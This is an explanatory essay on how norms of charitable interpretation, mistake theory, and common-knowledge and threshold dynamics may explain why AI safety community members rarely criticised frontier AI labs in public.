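# Charitable interpretation, mistake theory and the accountability of AI labs in the AI safety community

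## The AI safety community and its norms of charity

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, forum writers, funders and organisations that work on the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its members came to the subject through LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009, or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. From early on, members of the community worked for, funded and advised the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. For years few of them criticised the labs in public.

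That reticence is puzzling, because private doubt seems to have been common. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published in April 2017, Benjamin Ross Hoffman reported that he had talked about the lab with many people who worried about AI risk. They often tried to "steelman" it, or build the strongest case for it, but none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. In a comment under the post, he added that the lab had publicly promised things that experts thought harmful, and that few people had complained publicly. By his account, then, people argued for a view they did not hold and kept their doubts quiet. One man's account of his own conversations is thin evidence about a whole community, and because Hoffman was already a critic, his friends may have told him what he wanted to hear.

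One possible explanation lies in the community's manners: its rules for how to treat people with whom one disagrees.

### The labs and the funder

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It later added a for-profit arm, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a company that would put safety first.

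Leaders of all three have said that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, which makes the labs unusual targets of suspicion. They used the safety community's language and hired some of its members, whereas a tobacco company that denied the link between smoking and cancer was plainly opposed to the doctors. Hoffman had shared a house with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was working at OpenAI when the post appeared.

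Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the field's main funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Dewey, then the officer in charge of its AI programme, said in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the subject was taking up a lot of senior staff time. Dewey divided the danger into misalignment risks, where AI systems do not reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which come from how influential actors respond to advanced AI. Frontier labs are influential actors in this sense, and Open Philanthropy made a large grant to one that same year.

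### Charity as a condition of understanding

The phrase "principle of charity" comes from the philosophy of language. Neil L. Wilson introduced it in 1959 as a rule for working out whom a speaker means by a name, which had little to do with being nice. The rule is to choose the person who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In Wilson's example, a man named Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused the ablative absolute, and married Boadicea. Four of these five statements are true of Julius Caesar, and only one is true of Boadicea's real husband. The charitable reading is therefore that Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

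W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to whole languages in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing and asking. Quine thought that if the linguist's translations have the speakers asserting obvious absurdities, the translations are more likely to be wrong than the speakers.

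Donald Davidson strengthened the principle further in the 1970s. An interpreter who starts from scratch knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and needs to know one to work out the other. Someone who looks at a ketch and says "yawl" may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. Davidson's solution is to assume that speakers are mostly right about the things around them, and to infer the meaning of their words from that assumption. Charity in this sense is a requirement of interpretation rather than an optional courtesy, because an interpreter who assumed that most of a speaker's beliefs were false would have no way to tell what any of them were about.

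Wilson, Quine and Davidson use charity to interpret what people mean. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, so his account does not address lying. None of the three gives a reason to think that a company's mission statement is sincere.

### From philosophy to forum rule

The writers and readers around LessWrong, who call themselves rationalists, turned this condition of understanding into a rule of conduct. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became the group's best-known blogger, summed up the ethos of his blog Slate Star Codex as charity over absurdity. He meant that if you cannot see how someone could believe something so stupid, you should assume you have misunderstood them before you assume their reasoning is bad.

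Steelmanning goes a step further by improving on what the other person said. The word is older than the practice. Word Spy's dictionary entry for *steel man* traces it to a 2003 joke on a sceptics' forum about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn to steel. It entered LessWrong's vocabulary through *Better Disagreement*, an October 2011 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who later made grants on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser used a ranking of kinds of disagreement by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, which runs from name-calling at level 0, through contradiction and counterargument, to refuting the other side's central point at level 6. A blogger writing as Black Belt Bayesian had added level 7, which is to repair the opponent's argument and then refute the repaired version.

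Questions about motive are at level 1 in this ranking, just above insults. Graham's example is a senator who argues that senators should be paid more. Replying that a senator would say that may be relevant, but if the argument is bad, a critic should be able to say what is wrong with it.

This is good advice for judging arguments, because anyone can check the reasons for and against a pay rise, but it works much less well for promises. If the senator promises to vote against a pay rise next year, the senator's interest in the money is some of the best evidence about whether the promise will hold. Much of what the labs told the safety community consisted of promises about how they would behave once their models became dangerous. A reader who had learned to place motive near the bottom of the scale was likely to undervalue the labs' motives as evidence of whether they would keep those promises.

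LessWrong users saw problems with steelmanning from the start. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post advised people to build the improved argument privately, since an opponent who hears it may well take it for a straw man. Another answered that mathematicians repair each other's proofs all the time without hurt feelings, though mathematics is a special case because everybody can see which steps hold. In *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, the user gothgirl420666 observed that most people on the site counted both habits as "Very Good Rationalist Virtues", admitted to following them more or less automatically, and worried about the exceptions. LessWrong's *Steelmanning* entry lists a 2022 post by Rob Bensinger whose title calls charity "bad" and steelmanning "niche". Bensinger preferred civility and the ability to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating opponents' views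 so well that they would accept the statement as their own.

Hoffman's report points to a further weakness of steelmanning, which is that nobody has to retract a steelman that turns out to be wrong. The person who built it may not believe it, and the lab has not asserted it.

The norm against partisan politics came earlier than either of these habits. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published in February 2007, Yudkowsky argued that political argument sets off instincts from a time when being on the wrong side could get a person killed. In his account, people treat arguments as soldiers, so questioning an argument for their own side feels like stabbing their troops in the back. He advised drawing examples from outside current politics where possible, and resisting the urge to take a dig at the other party even when it is at fault. He said he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, but that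 qualification became less widely known than the title.

### Alexander's "Conflict Vs. Mistake"

Alexander gives the fullest statement of the outlook behind these habits in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (24 January 2018). He took the distinction from an online commenter called no_bear_so_low. *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, relates it to an older split in sociology between conflict theory and structural functionalism, which explains institutions by what they do for society as a whole.

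In Alexander's account, mistake theorists treat politics as medicine, with the state as the patient and everyone involved as a doctor with an opinion about the cure. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war between blocs with different interests over whom the state will serve.

The two camps therefore want different things from debate. Mistake theorists see it as a way for the doctors to pool what they know, and they care less about who wins on a given question than about whether debate tends to reach the truth over time. Conflict theorists give debate a minor clarifying role. In their view, an employee can debate a pay rise with the boss, but the result depends on how much power each has, and a boss who keeps appealing to moral principle is probably making a poor offer.

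The mistake theorist assumes that both sides want a good outcome and that each has its share of experts and trolls. The mistake theorist thinks it doesn't matter who paid for an argument, while the conflict theorist thinks it matters a great deal. In Alexander's parody, whenever somebody proposes taking a little money from the rich, an expert gives a slide presentation claiming that this would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt.

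Mistake theorists give power little role in their account of politics. They treat the sides as symmetrical and think the remedy is more intelligence, meaning cleverer experts and voters able to recognise them. Passion, they think, only gets in the way. Conflict theorists start from an imbalance of power in which a few people have money and influence, and the many, whose advantage is numbers, can win only if they organise. In their view, staying neutral between the two sides helps the powerful.

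Mistake theorists think conflict theorists have never understood the principle of charity, or Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity explains better, while conflict theorists think mistake theorists are the enemy, or at best people protecting a comfortable neutrality.

Alexander placed his own blog among the "hard" mistake theorists, who think that most disputed questions are difficult, rather than the "easy" ones, who think that stupid people keep getting simple things wrong. He admitted that he had inconsistently treated conflict theory itself as an easy mistake, one that an introductory philosophy course would correct, and he now thought this had been wrong. He still thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general, but he was less confident of this than before.

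Alexander's readers responded to the essay at once. In a follow-up that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried on 26 January, he offered survey data from his readers as a sign that the distinction captured something real, but conceded that no survey question quite matched it. He conceded more three days later in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*.

The most damaging comment was about an example Alexander had used to show why mistake theorists value open debate. He had imagined a hospital patient who learns that the drug company Pfizer owns the hospital, fires doctors who prescribe rival products and suppresses studies of side effects. A Tumblr user, unknought, replied that this patient has discovered a powerful organisation whose interests conflict with the patient's own, and that there could hardly be a clearer case of conflict theory being right. The same user objected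 to the essay's treatment of principal-agent problems as part of mistake theory. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another person's behalf has different goals from that person, so it is a conflict of interest by definition. Alexander agreed with both points.

He explained that he had meant both types as caricatures, and that everybody combines them in some proportion. A mistake theorist who thought that tobacco executives merely read the health statistics differently would be as ridiculous as any conspiracy theorist. He wrote that self-interested parties of course exist, and that the real difference is one of emphasis. Some people see government as a common project with some corruption in it, while others see it as a system for handing out favours that occasionally feeds the hungry.

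Alexander maintained that he practically never believed anyone outside public relations and lobbying was a "shill", someone who argues against their own beliefs for pay or advantage. When a think tank publishes a biased paper, he assumes that it hired people who already agreed with it, whose bias then shaped the paper. He added that if the problem is bias, this sounds like mistake theory again, since one could in principle argue people out of a bias.

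That last step is weaker than it looks. If an organisation hires for agreement and rewards people for continuing to agree, a critic who persuades one employee changes very little, because that employee leaves and another believer replaces them. Changing the incentives would help, and critics can ask for that without calling anybody a liar. A commenter named Doug made the related point that when a mistake lasts long enough, some people's careers come to depend on it, and correcting it then means a fight.

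Alexander's essay set off months of argument among rationalists, as *Some Remarks on the Nature of Political Conflict* noted later that year. Within a month, Ngo's *In defence of conflict theory* (2018) disputed that conflict theory was less helpful than mistake theory. The blog post *Blind spot* (2018) was harsher, and accused Alexander and people like him of dreading conflict so much that they sometimes denied it existed. Given the concessions of 29 January, this accusation does not fit what Alexander wrote, though it may better describe how some of his readers behaved.

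### Three claims that people merge

In much of the later dispute about the labs, people conflate three assumptions that have separate justifications. Suppose a lab promises to stop training if its models become dangerous.

| Assumption | Applied to the promise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity about meaning | "Dangerous" has some sensible reading, and the lab intends that one | The lab's own explanation of the word, or its use of the word elsewhere |
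| Charity about motives | The people who wrote the promise intend to keep it | Private remarks or internal plans at odds with it |
| Mistake theory about the dispute | If the lab and its critics shared all their evidence, they would agree on when to stop | Both sides accept the same facts and still want different things |

Davidson's argument supports only the assumption about meaning. A critic has to work out what the promise means before testing it, and one who picks the silliest reading will refute a claim nobody made. The assumption about motives is an empirical guess about particular people, and evidence can overturn it. Mistake theory is a guess about the structure of a whole dispute.

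One can hold any of these without the others. Alexander's essay allows for "hard" conflict theorists, who grant that their opponents are decent people with an intelligible view of the world but still expect a struggle because the two sides want different worlds. Conversely, John Schilling, a commenter whom Alexander quoted, held that mistake theory is compatible with thorough selfishness on all sides. On his account, the plutocrats want to get richer at the expense of the poor and the poor want to tear down the plutocrats, but both would still do better to negotiate. A person could take this view of a frontier lab without trusting any of its executives.

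Problems arise when people treat charity about meaning as requiring the other two kinds as well. A forum that asks its members to read each other carefully is enforcing a rule of interpretation. If its moderators also forbid cynical explanations of what people do, they are settling an empirical question by decree, in the area where a powerful organisation would most like it settled. Critics can also have good reason to discount a paper without doubting anyone's honesty, as in Alexander's example of a think tank whose staff all believe what they write.

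### Why the community adopted these norms

The first purpose of the norms was to find errors, including one's own. Black Belt Bayesian wrote that people who want the truth, rather than to be on the right side of a dispute, fix their opponents' arguments before refuting them. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, which people may miss if they only refute the argument. One commenter on *Better Disagreement* said that he made steel men because doing so might force him to change his mind. Finding errors mattered more in AI safety than in most fields because in 2017 nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligent machine, so the field had to rely mostly on the quality of its arguments.

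Charity also kept opponents in the discussion. Yudkowsky argued against digs at the Republican Party because some readers would be Republicans, who might think that only a few rogues were at fault. A participant in the *Better Disagreement* thread said that charity can let people save face. If they are offered a better reading of their own claim, they can adopt it without admitting that they ever held the worse one.

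Members of the AI safety community who hoped to persuade lab researchers to take safety seriously had a strong practical reason to avoid sounding like their enemy, because relations with machine-learning researchers were already poor. In the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one commenter described an acquaintance in a top machine-learning group who worried more about being murdered by rationalists than about superintelligence. The commenter called that view extreme, but added that most researchers in the field thought people who feared superintelligence were cranks. Someone from a machine-learning start-up disagreed, and said that colleagues there had discussed the risk seriously over lunch. Another participant warned that an arms race among researchers who feared violence from the safety side would be much worse than an ordinary one, and said the right course was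 to state concerns openly and look for legitimate remedies.

The third reason was the damage that false accusations do. Strangers arguing in writing often honestly misread each other, and a charge of bad faith is very hard to answer, since a liar would deny it too. In the same thread, an anonymous user said that LessWrong members had sent death threats over the user's own AI project. A regular replied that such threats were serious enough to require names and documents, and that vague accusations from throwaway accounts tend to grow with each retelling. The anonymous user declined to give names, for fear of drawing more attention, so readers could not tell whether the user was a frightened victim or the story was a hoax. Demanding evidence protects people from slander, but it also silences some people who are telling the truth, because those with the most to fear are the least able to produce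 evidence in public.

Game theory offers another argument for charitable norms. Fluffy Buffalo, a commenter quoted by Alexander, compared conflict theory to a bad equilibrium, because if everyone acts on the belief that the other side is ruthless and power-hungry, there will soon be ruthless people on every side. On this view, good faith is worth protecting because it is hard to rebuild. But Fluffy Buffalo also pointed out that a strong faction that refuses to follow the mistake theorists' rules will do better than it should. The case for charitable norms is therefore strongest where most participants follow them and somebody can spot those who only pretend to. A small forum whose members argue with each other every week comes close to meeting these conditions, but a company that knows much more about its own plans than its critics do is far from meeting them.

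Some of the community's most careful members follow mistake theory in practice without being convinced that it is true. Wei Dai, a computer engineer long followed on LessWrong for his writing on decision theory and AI risk, wrote in a 2025 comment that he was unsure whether mistake theory or conflict theory was right. He thought the answer depended partly on metaethics, because if everyone should eventually arrive at the same values, then today's conflicts are really mistakes. He thought nobody would know soon whether that is so, and that the truth could easily be a mixture of the two theories.

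In practice he leans towards mistake-theoretic work. If conflict theory is true, he said, he is "kind of screwed anyway", because he has little talent for that sort of struggle and few of the connections it takes. He thinks some decision makers may be impossible to persuade, but others, such as the people who work on AI advisers, may listen. He also thinks anyone who is properly uncertain about ethics should be uncertain how selfish to be, so a person who grabs power at the world's expense is making a mistake even by their own standards. He tries not to get in the way of people on his side who do conflict-theoretic work, and does not berate them for "bad epistemics", the rationalists' phrase for poor habits of reasoning.

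His first reason concerns what he is good at, not which theory is true, and most people who came to AI safety through a website about careful argument could give the same reason. A community that recruits this way will put most of its effort into persuasion whether or not the situation calls for it. Wei Dai's restraint towards people who choose the other kind of work would let a division of labour survive. That restraint is harder for a charitable community than it may seem, because the other kind of work involves accusations about motive, which such a community has learned to discount.

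## How a widely shared doubt can stay private

People who publicly discount accusations about motive may still have private doubts about a lab, like those Hoffman heard in 2017. Each of these doubters could have known that a few friends agreed without knowing what the rest of the community thought.

### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, though each may believe that nobody else knows. Then one of them says aloud that Peter will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but his lateness is now common knowledge, which means that each student knows about it, knows that the others know, knows that the others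 know this too, and so on without end.

The philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate when each wants to do what the others do. The game theorist Robert Aumann formalized it mathematically in the 1970s. In Aumann's version, each person's information leaves some situations that the person cannot tell apart. A chain starts at the actual situation, and each step moves to a situation that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach.

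Suppose Ann emails Ben that she distrusts a lab, and Ben reads the email but never replies. Both now know that Ann distrusts the lab. But Ann cannot rule out that the email never arrived, and if it hadn't, Ben could not rule out that she trusts the lab. This chain of possibilities leads to a situation in which Ann trusts the lab, so her distrust is not common knowledge.

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains why this matters for joint action. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part only if enough others do. Someone may be willing to join a protest only if it is too large for the police to break up. Secretly giving a leaflet to every such person will not get them onto the street, because each needs to know that the others have read it and are confident enough of everyone else to turn up. Chwe also gives the example of two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the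 pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each will get off only if the other does. One of them may hear the shout and see the other look up, but still stay on the bus for fear that the other did not see him.

Criticism of a lab is a coordination problem to the extent that critics are safer and more effective in numbers. A lab can stop talking to one critic, but it can't easily stop talking to most of the people it hopes to hire. Someone with nothing to lose can write a post without knowing whether others will join in.

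A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much a public statement of a known fact can change. Some of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one face is dirty, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. If there are two messy guests, each can see the other, so both already knew what the cook announced. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if the other had been the only messy guest, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring, so their own face must be dirty too. At the second ring both wipe their faces. With more messy guests, it takes one ring for each of them. Without the announcement, none of them would work out that their own face was dirty, however many times the cook rang.

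People do not reason through endless layers of who knows what, but they act differently when knowledge is common rather than merely shared. In an experiment reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014), participants could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had found out privately. Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, describes a field study of a radio soap opera that had an effect only when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Paternotte, in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, defines common knowledge for people with limited reasoning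 powers, and shows that this definition amounts to a kind of shared probability: everyone is fairly sure of the fact, fairly sure that the others are fairly sure, and so on. The AI safety community would have needed only this kind of common knowledge.

Like the cook's announcement, Hoffman's 2017 post openly told doubters that others had doubts. But it lacked the cook's authority. Readers had to take Hoffman's word for what unnamed people had told him, and they knew that other readers might not believe him.

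Chwe observes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication. Nobody censored the safety community, but where people voice doubts freely over dinner and feel they should not post them, the effect on what they know about each other is similar.

### Judging incidents one at a time

People can only hide a doubt they have, and charitable reading can keep one from forming. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts with a 10% probability that a lab is insincere about safety. Over several years there are five incidents, each twice as likely if the lab is insincere as if it is sincere. Once we know whether the lab is sincere, learning of one incident doesn't change the probability of another.

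Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% probability that the lab is insincere means odds of 1 to 9. Each incident doubles the first number, so the reader's estimate rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% after the first four. After the fifth, the odds are 32 to 9, which is a probability of 32/41, or 78%.

A reader might instead consider each incident charitably, find the innocent explanation still more likely, and return to the original 10% before the next one. The odds would then be 2 to 9 after each of the five incidents, so the estimate would rise to 18% each time but never higher.

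This error is hard to notice because each verdict is reasonable. At odds of 2 to 9, the innocent explanation is more than four times as likely as the alternative, so an accusation based on that evidence would usually be wrong. The mistake is to discard the small suspicion that remains. Online discussion makes this easier because a thread is usually about one incident, and a commenter who brings up the previous four can seem to hold a grudge.

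The same loss can occur when nobody forgets anything. Suppose five people each learn of one incident that the other four have not heard about. Each arrives at a probability of 18%, which is too low to accuse anybody, and keeps quiet. None of them knows that their combined evidence supports a probability of 78%.

The result depends on the inputs. If each incident is only 1.2 times as likely with an insincere lab as with a sincere one, five of them raise the probability of insincerity from 10% to about 22%. If all five followed from a single bad decision, they should count for little more than one. Good conduct is also evidence. Ten kept promises, each 0.9 times as likely from an insincere lab, would lower the 78% to 55%. A critic who counts only the failures will therefore overestimate the probability that the lab is insincere.

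### The cost of speaking first

Someone who has added up the evidence and reached 78% may still say nothing. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices, such as joining a riot or a strike, whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person sees more benefit than cost in acting and does so too. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, because a lone striker in an insecure job has more to lose.

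His main example is a crowd in a square, but the same reasoning applies to 100 imaginary people who doubt a lab. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must criticise the lab before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have spoken. Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still criticises the lab, but nobody follows, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

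Let r(t) be the share of the group that has spoken by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold for speaking is at most x. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the share stops changing when F(r) = r. Two groups with almost the same F can end up with very different shares of people who have spoken.

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one of the two crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A lab that took the 99 silent people for supporters would be wrong. The warning applies equally to critics of the labs who assume that a silent community is full of frightened doubters.

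Later work suggests that public criticism need not be so fragile. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally depart from their thresholds at random, and found that the outcome then depended less on small gaps between people's thresholds. At one of their settings, people departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. These random departures can also start action in a group where nobody would otherwise go first. In an extreme case they describe, all the members are eager to act but wait because each needs one other person to begin.

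Chwe argues that bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is, largely because they assume that people never communicate in both directions. In his own model, people tell their friends what their thresholds are. For example, four people might each be willing to criticise a lab if at least three of them do so in total. If they form a square, each knows the thresholds of only two neighbours. Each then knows of three willing people, including themselves, but cannot be sure that the neighbours also know of three, so nobody speaks. If three of the four are all friends with one another, those three can count on each other and they speak, because close-knit groups form the common knowledge that collective action needs.

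Many members of the AI safety community worked together, and some lived together. This makes it harder to believe the theory that they stayed silent because they could not learn one another's views. People in such a community should know exactly what others in their own small circle think, but they may know much less about what other circles think. The theory better explains why friends who agreed about a lab did not know how many other groups of friends agreed with them.

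The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people who are afraid to oppose something often say they support it instead of just keeping quiet. He called this preference falsification, and defined a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In his model, people choose a public position by weighing what it does for their reputation against the discomfort of betraying their own view. They give little weight to its effect on the country, because one person's influence is so small. The reward for backing a side grows with that side's apparent support, so a regime that most people privately hate can look secure even to its enemies. A CIA study of September 1977 described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, and he left the country 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of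 1978 that the Shah would survive it.

Parts of this model fit the safety community badly. Kuran assumes that everyone publicly backs one side or the other, but a forum member can choose not to post. A researcher with friends at a lab might also reasonably think that what they say would make a difference. Strictly, the term covers only people who praised a lab while privately doubting it. The people Hoffman described, who steelmanned OpenAI without believing in it, come close, though someone who says openly that they are giving the best case for a view has not misstated their own view.

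### Keeping quiet to prevent harm

People may also sincerely believe that a true criticism would do damage. *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), by the former AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, is about an invented charity called People Against Drowning Puppies, which reports that it saved 2,170 puppies last year on a budget of $1.2 million, or $553 each. One character, Carter, has talked to former employees and calculates that the real number is 138, or about $8,700 each. Another character, Quinn, replies that it is bad to say this whether or not it is true, because the charity is a good one and criticism will reduce its donations, so more puppies will drown.

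Carter objects that the argument is circular, because Quinn assumes that the charity is good and uses that assumption to exclude evidence that might overturn it. When Carter asks why Quinn thinks the charity is good, Quinn answers that the staff seem nice and hardworking, and that they might be guilty of motivated reasoning but would never consciously lie. Quinn adds that calling them dishonest could start an all-out rhetorical war. The discussion has now moved from counting puppies to the much harder task of predicting the social effects of a statement.

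They eventually agree that a community may weigh consequences when it sets general rules, such as a rule protecting privacy, and that individuals may choose to keep something back. But they also agree that when people are arguing about whether a claim is true, nobody may object that saying it is harmful.

Doubts about a lab can still stay private because Taylor's rule makes an exception for individuals. If 50 people each decide on their own that voicing their criticism would do more harm than good, the public hears none of it, even though none of them has broken the rule.

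Others then draw conclusions from the silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks experts are equally likely to trust or doubt a lab, and that doubting experts would speak up 80% of the time. If the experts stay silent, the outsider will lower their estimate of the probability of doubt from 50% to 17%. But if doubting experts in fact speak up only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%, and the outsider has mistaken discretion for trust. Insiders can make the same mistake about each other if each thinks their own reasons for discretion are unusual.

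Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and long-standing effective altruist, thought the puppy charity was a bad example. In *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), he wrote that exposing it clearly has good consequences, since effective altruists can't compare charities if they can't share bad news about them. He offered a harder case, in which a researcher's small study finds raised autism rates among infants who received a new vaccine. Kaufman thought the researcher should tell colleagues and the regulator and seek funding for a larger study. Going to the newspapers could produce headlines that discourage parents from using other vaccines, and people would die of measles. Someone replying in the *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* thread accepted that the researcher might avoid the press, but only after taking the result seriously, since others could have found the same thing and hidden it.

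Kaufman's general advice was to talk freely among friends and colleagues and to take more care with large audiences. This is sensible for vaccine studies, but when a whole community follows it in discussing a lab, everybody's doubts circulate in private and never become common knowledge.

Another reply to the *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, apparently by Scott Alexander, argued Quinn's case better than Quinn had. It said that someone who is 90% sure that a charity is dishonest should say so. Someone who is only 55% sure would have a 45% chance of damaging honest people's reputations by doing the same, and might do better to consult close friends, ask the charity to explain itself, or publicly ask whether anyone can make sense of its figures. The reply did not mention that a public question, while accusing nobody, also gives the four other people who each know of one incident a place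 to add what they know.

One participant in the thread believed that the prospect of advanced AI makes it less valuable to stop global warming, but was willing never to say so in real life, because many listeners would respond by dismissing advanced AI. The reason was guilt about harming public discussion, which the commenter felt even when anonymous and with nothing to fear. A critic answered that this approach maximises the number of people who believe something, and would work just as well for selling Coke. The critic wanted speakers to give an audience information it can think with, and not to try to control its conclusion. Another reply pointed out that private deliberation depends on public information. Friends who meet to work out what they think mostly bring what they have read, so if everybody edits their public statements, the private discussion suffers too.

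Another proposal in the *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* thread was a kind of citadel, a forum where nobody may object to a statement because of its effects on the outside world. A second user wanted to be able to talk freely about which local organisations deserve money and prestige. The user who proposed the citadel replied that it should exclude such discussions. The forum would therefore have protected free inquiry into almost every subject, but not into the labs and funders that employed its members.

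Taylor had more trouble when the target was real. In another 2019 essay, Taylor called the case for human-level AI arriving soon a scam, arguing that people who predict it gain money and attention, whether or not they know they are exaggerating. One critic objected to using the word for people who honestly report unconsciously biased reasoning, and thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in favour of long timelines, or of either American political party. Taylor replied that people can see Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme without knowing how conscious he was of lying. Others doubted that people could debate AI timelines in public without bad consequences. A researcher whose tweet Taylor had quoted said the quotation was slightly out of context, and Taylor apologised and added a note.

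Six years later, a participant in that discussion who had been sceptical of the AI boom conceded that the boosters had been right that people underrated AI in 2019. The incentives Taylor described could all have been real without making the predictions false.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, tried to make talk about motives less inflammatory. *Assume Bad Faith* (2023) defines bad faith as a gap between a person's apparent reasons and their real ones. By this definition, a soldier in uniform who shoots at the enemy is acting in good faith despite meaning harm, unless the soldier waves a white flag first. Davis argues that hidden motives are so common that it makes no sense to treat them as grounds for exile. People who only want the right answer agree quickly, as when one friend thinks a concert is on Thursday and the other has just read on the website that it is on Friday. When a dispute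 lasts, there is usually another motive involved. Davis imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist who argue before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad, when their real dispute is over the wetland on which the owner wants to build.

Davis adds that bias and deception do much the same damage to someone trying to learn the facts. A person who reports that a green apple is red misleads the listener equally whether they are lying or wearing tinted glasses. Davis thinks most people should usually stick to the argument and treat motives as off-topic. The alternative is to propose a specific motive, which the other person can then dispute.

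A specific charge is also less risky to make. Accusing a lab's employee of bad faith threatens the relationship, but the employee can answer the claim that their shares give them a financial reason not to favour a slowdown. People should need fewer others to speak up with them before they make the specific charge, so their thresholds would fall.

The main objection in the replies was that Davis had overlooked the purpose of assuming good faith, which is to stop distrust from causing more distrust. Another commenter thought that many lasting disagreements come from different starting assumptions and involve no hidden motive. One reader of *Assume Bad Faith* noted that the two sides in the wetland example cannot just agree to drop the pretence, because the regulator will rule only on the birds. Davis also grants that equating bias with deception has a limit, since a biased person will often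 give way to a good argument, while a liar will keep lying until caught by someone with power over them.

### Other explanations of the silence

Some of the people who stayed silent may not have been hiding anything. In the example above, someone who has seen only the weaker evidence and puts the chance of insincerity at 22% has a doubt but has not reached a conclusion.

Others may have raised their concerns directly with the labs. A friend or adviser of a lab's leaders could hope to change a decision in a meeting, and a public attack might have ended those meetings. To an outsider, people who did this would look the same as people with no concerns.

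A third group may have distrusted a lab but thought its rivals were worse. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a post on the EA Forum, describes two companies, one with a 90% chance of ending the world and the other with an 80% chance of taking it over. Helping the second may reduce the danger, but it feels like endorsing evil. The puzzle is whether a deontological bar, a moral rule that holds even when breaking it would do good, forbids such help. People who decide it doesn't may think very badly of the company they support and still avoid criticism that would strengthen its rival.

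Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of the same person. They do lead to different predictions.

| Reason for silence | What an anonymous survey at the time would show | What would bring criticism into the open |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of speaking first | Much more distrust than in signed posts | A few early critics who come to no harm |
| Concern about the effects of criticism | Distrust, and a belief that public criticism does damage | A belief that the lab is no longer worth protecting |
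| Real uncertainty | Middling probabilities and many undecided answers | New evidence about the lab |
| Private persuasion | Distrust, and reports of concerns put to the lab | The failure of private talks |
| Worse alternatives | Distrust of the lab, and more distrust of its rivals | A safer rival, or a change in which lab looks worst |

Anonymous posts would help to show whether people stay silent out of fear or out of concern about the effects of criticism. Those who are afraid will probably criticise a lab more readily when nobody can identify them, while those who think criticism does damage will probably stay silent even then, like the commenter on global warming. An experiment could test the effect of judging incidents one at a time by showing some people five incidents together and others the same five a week apart, then comparing how far they trust the lab at the end.

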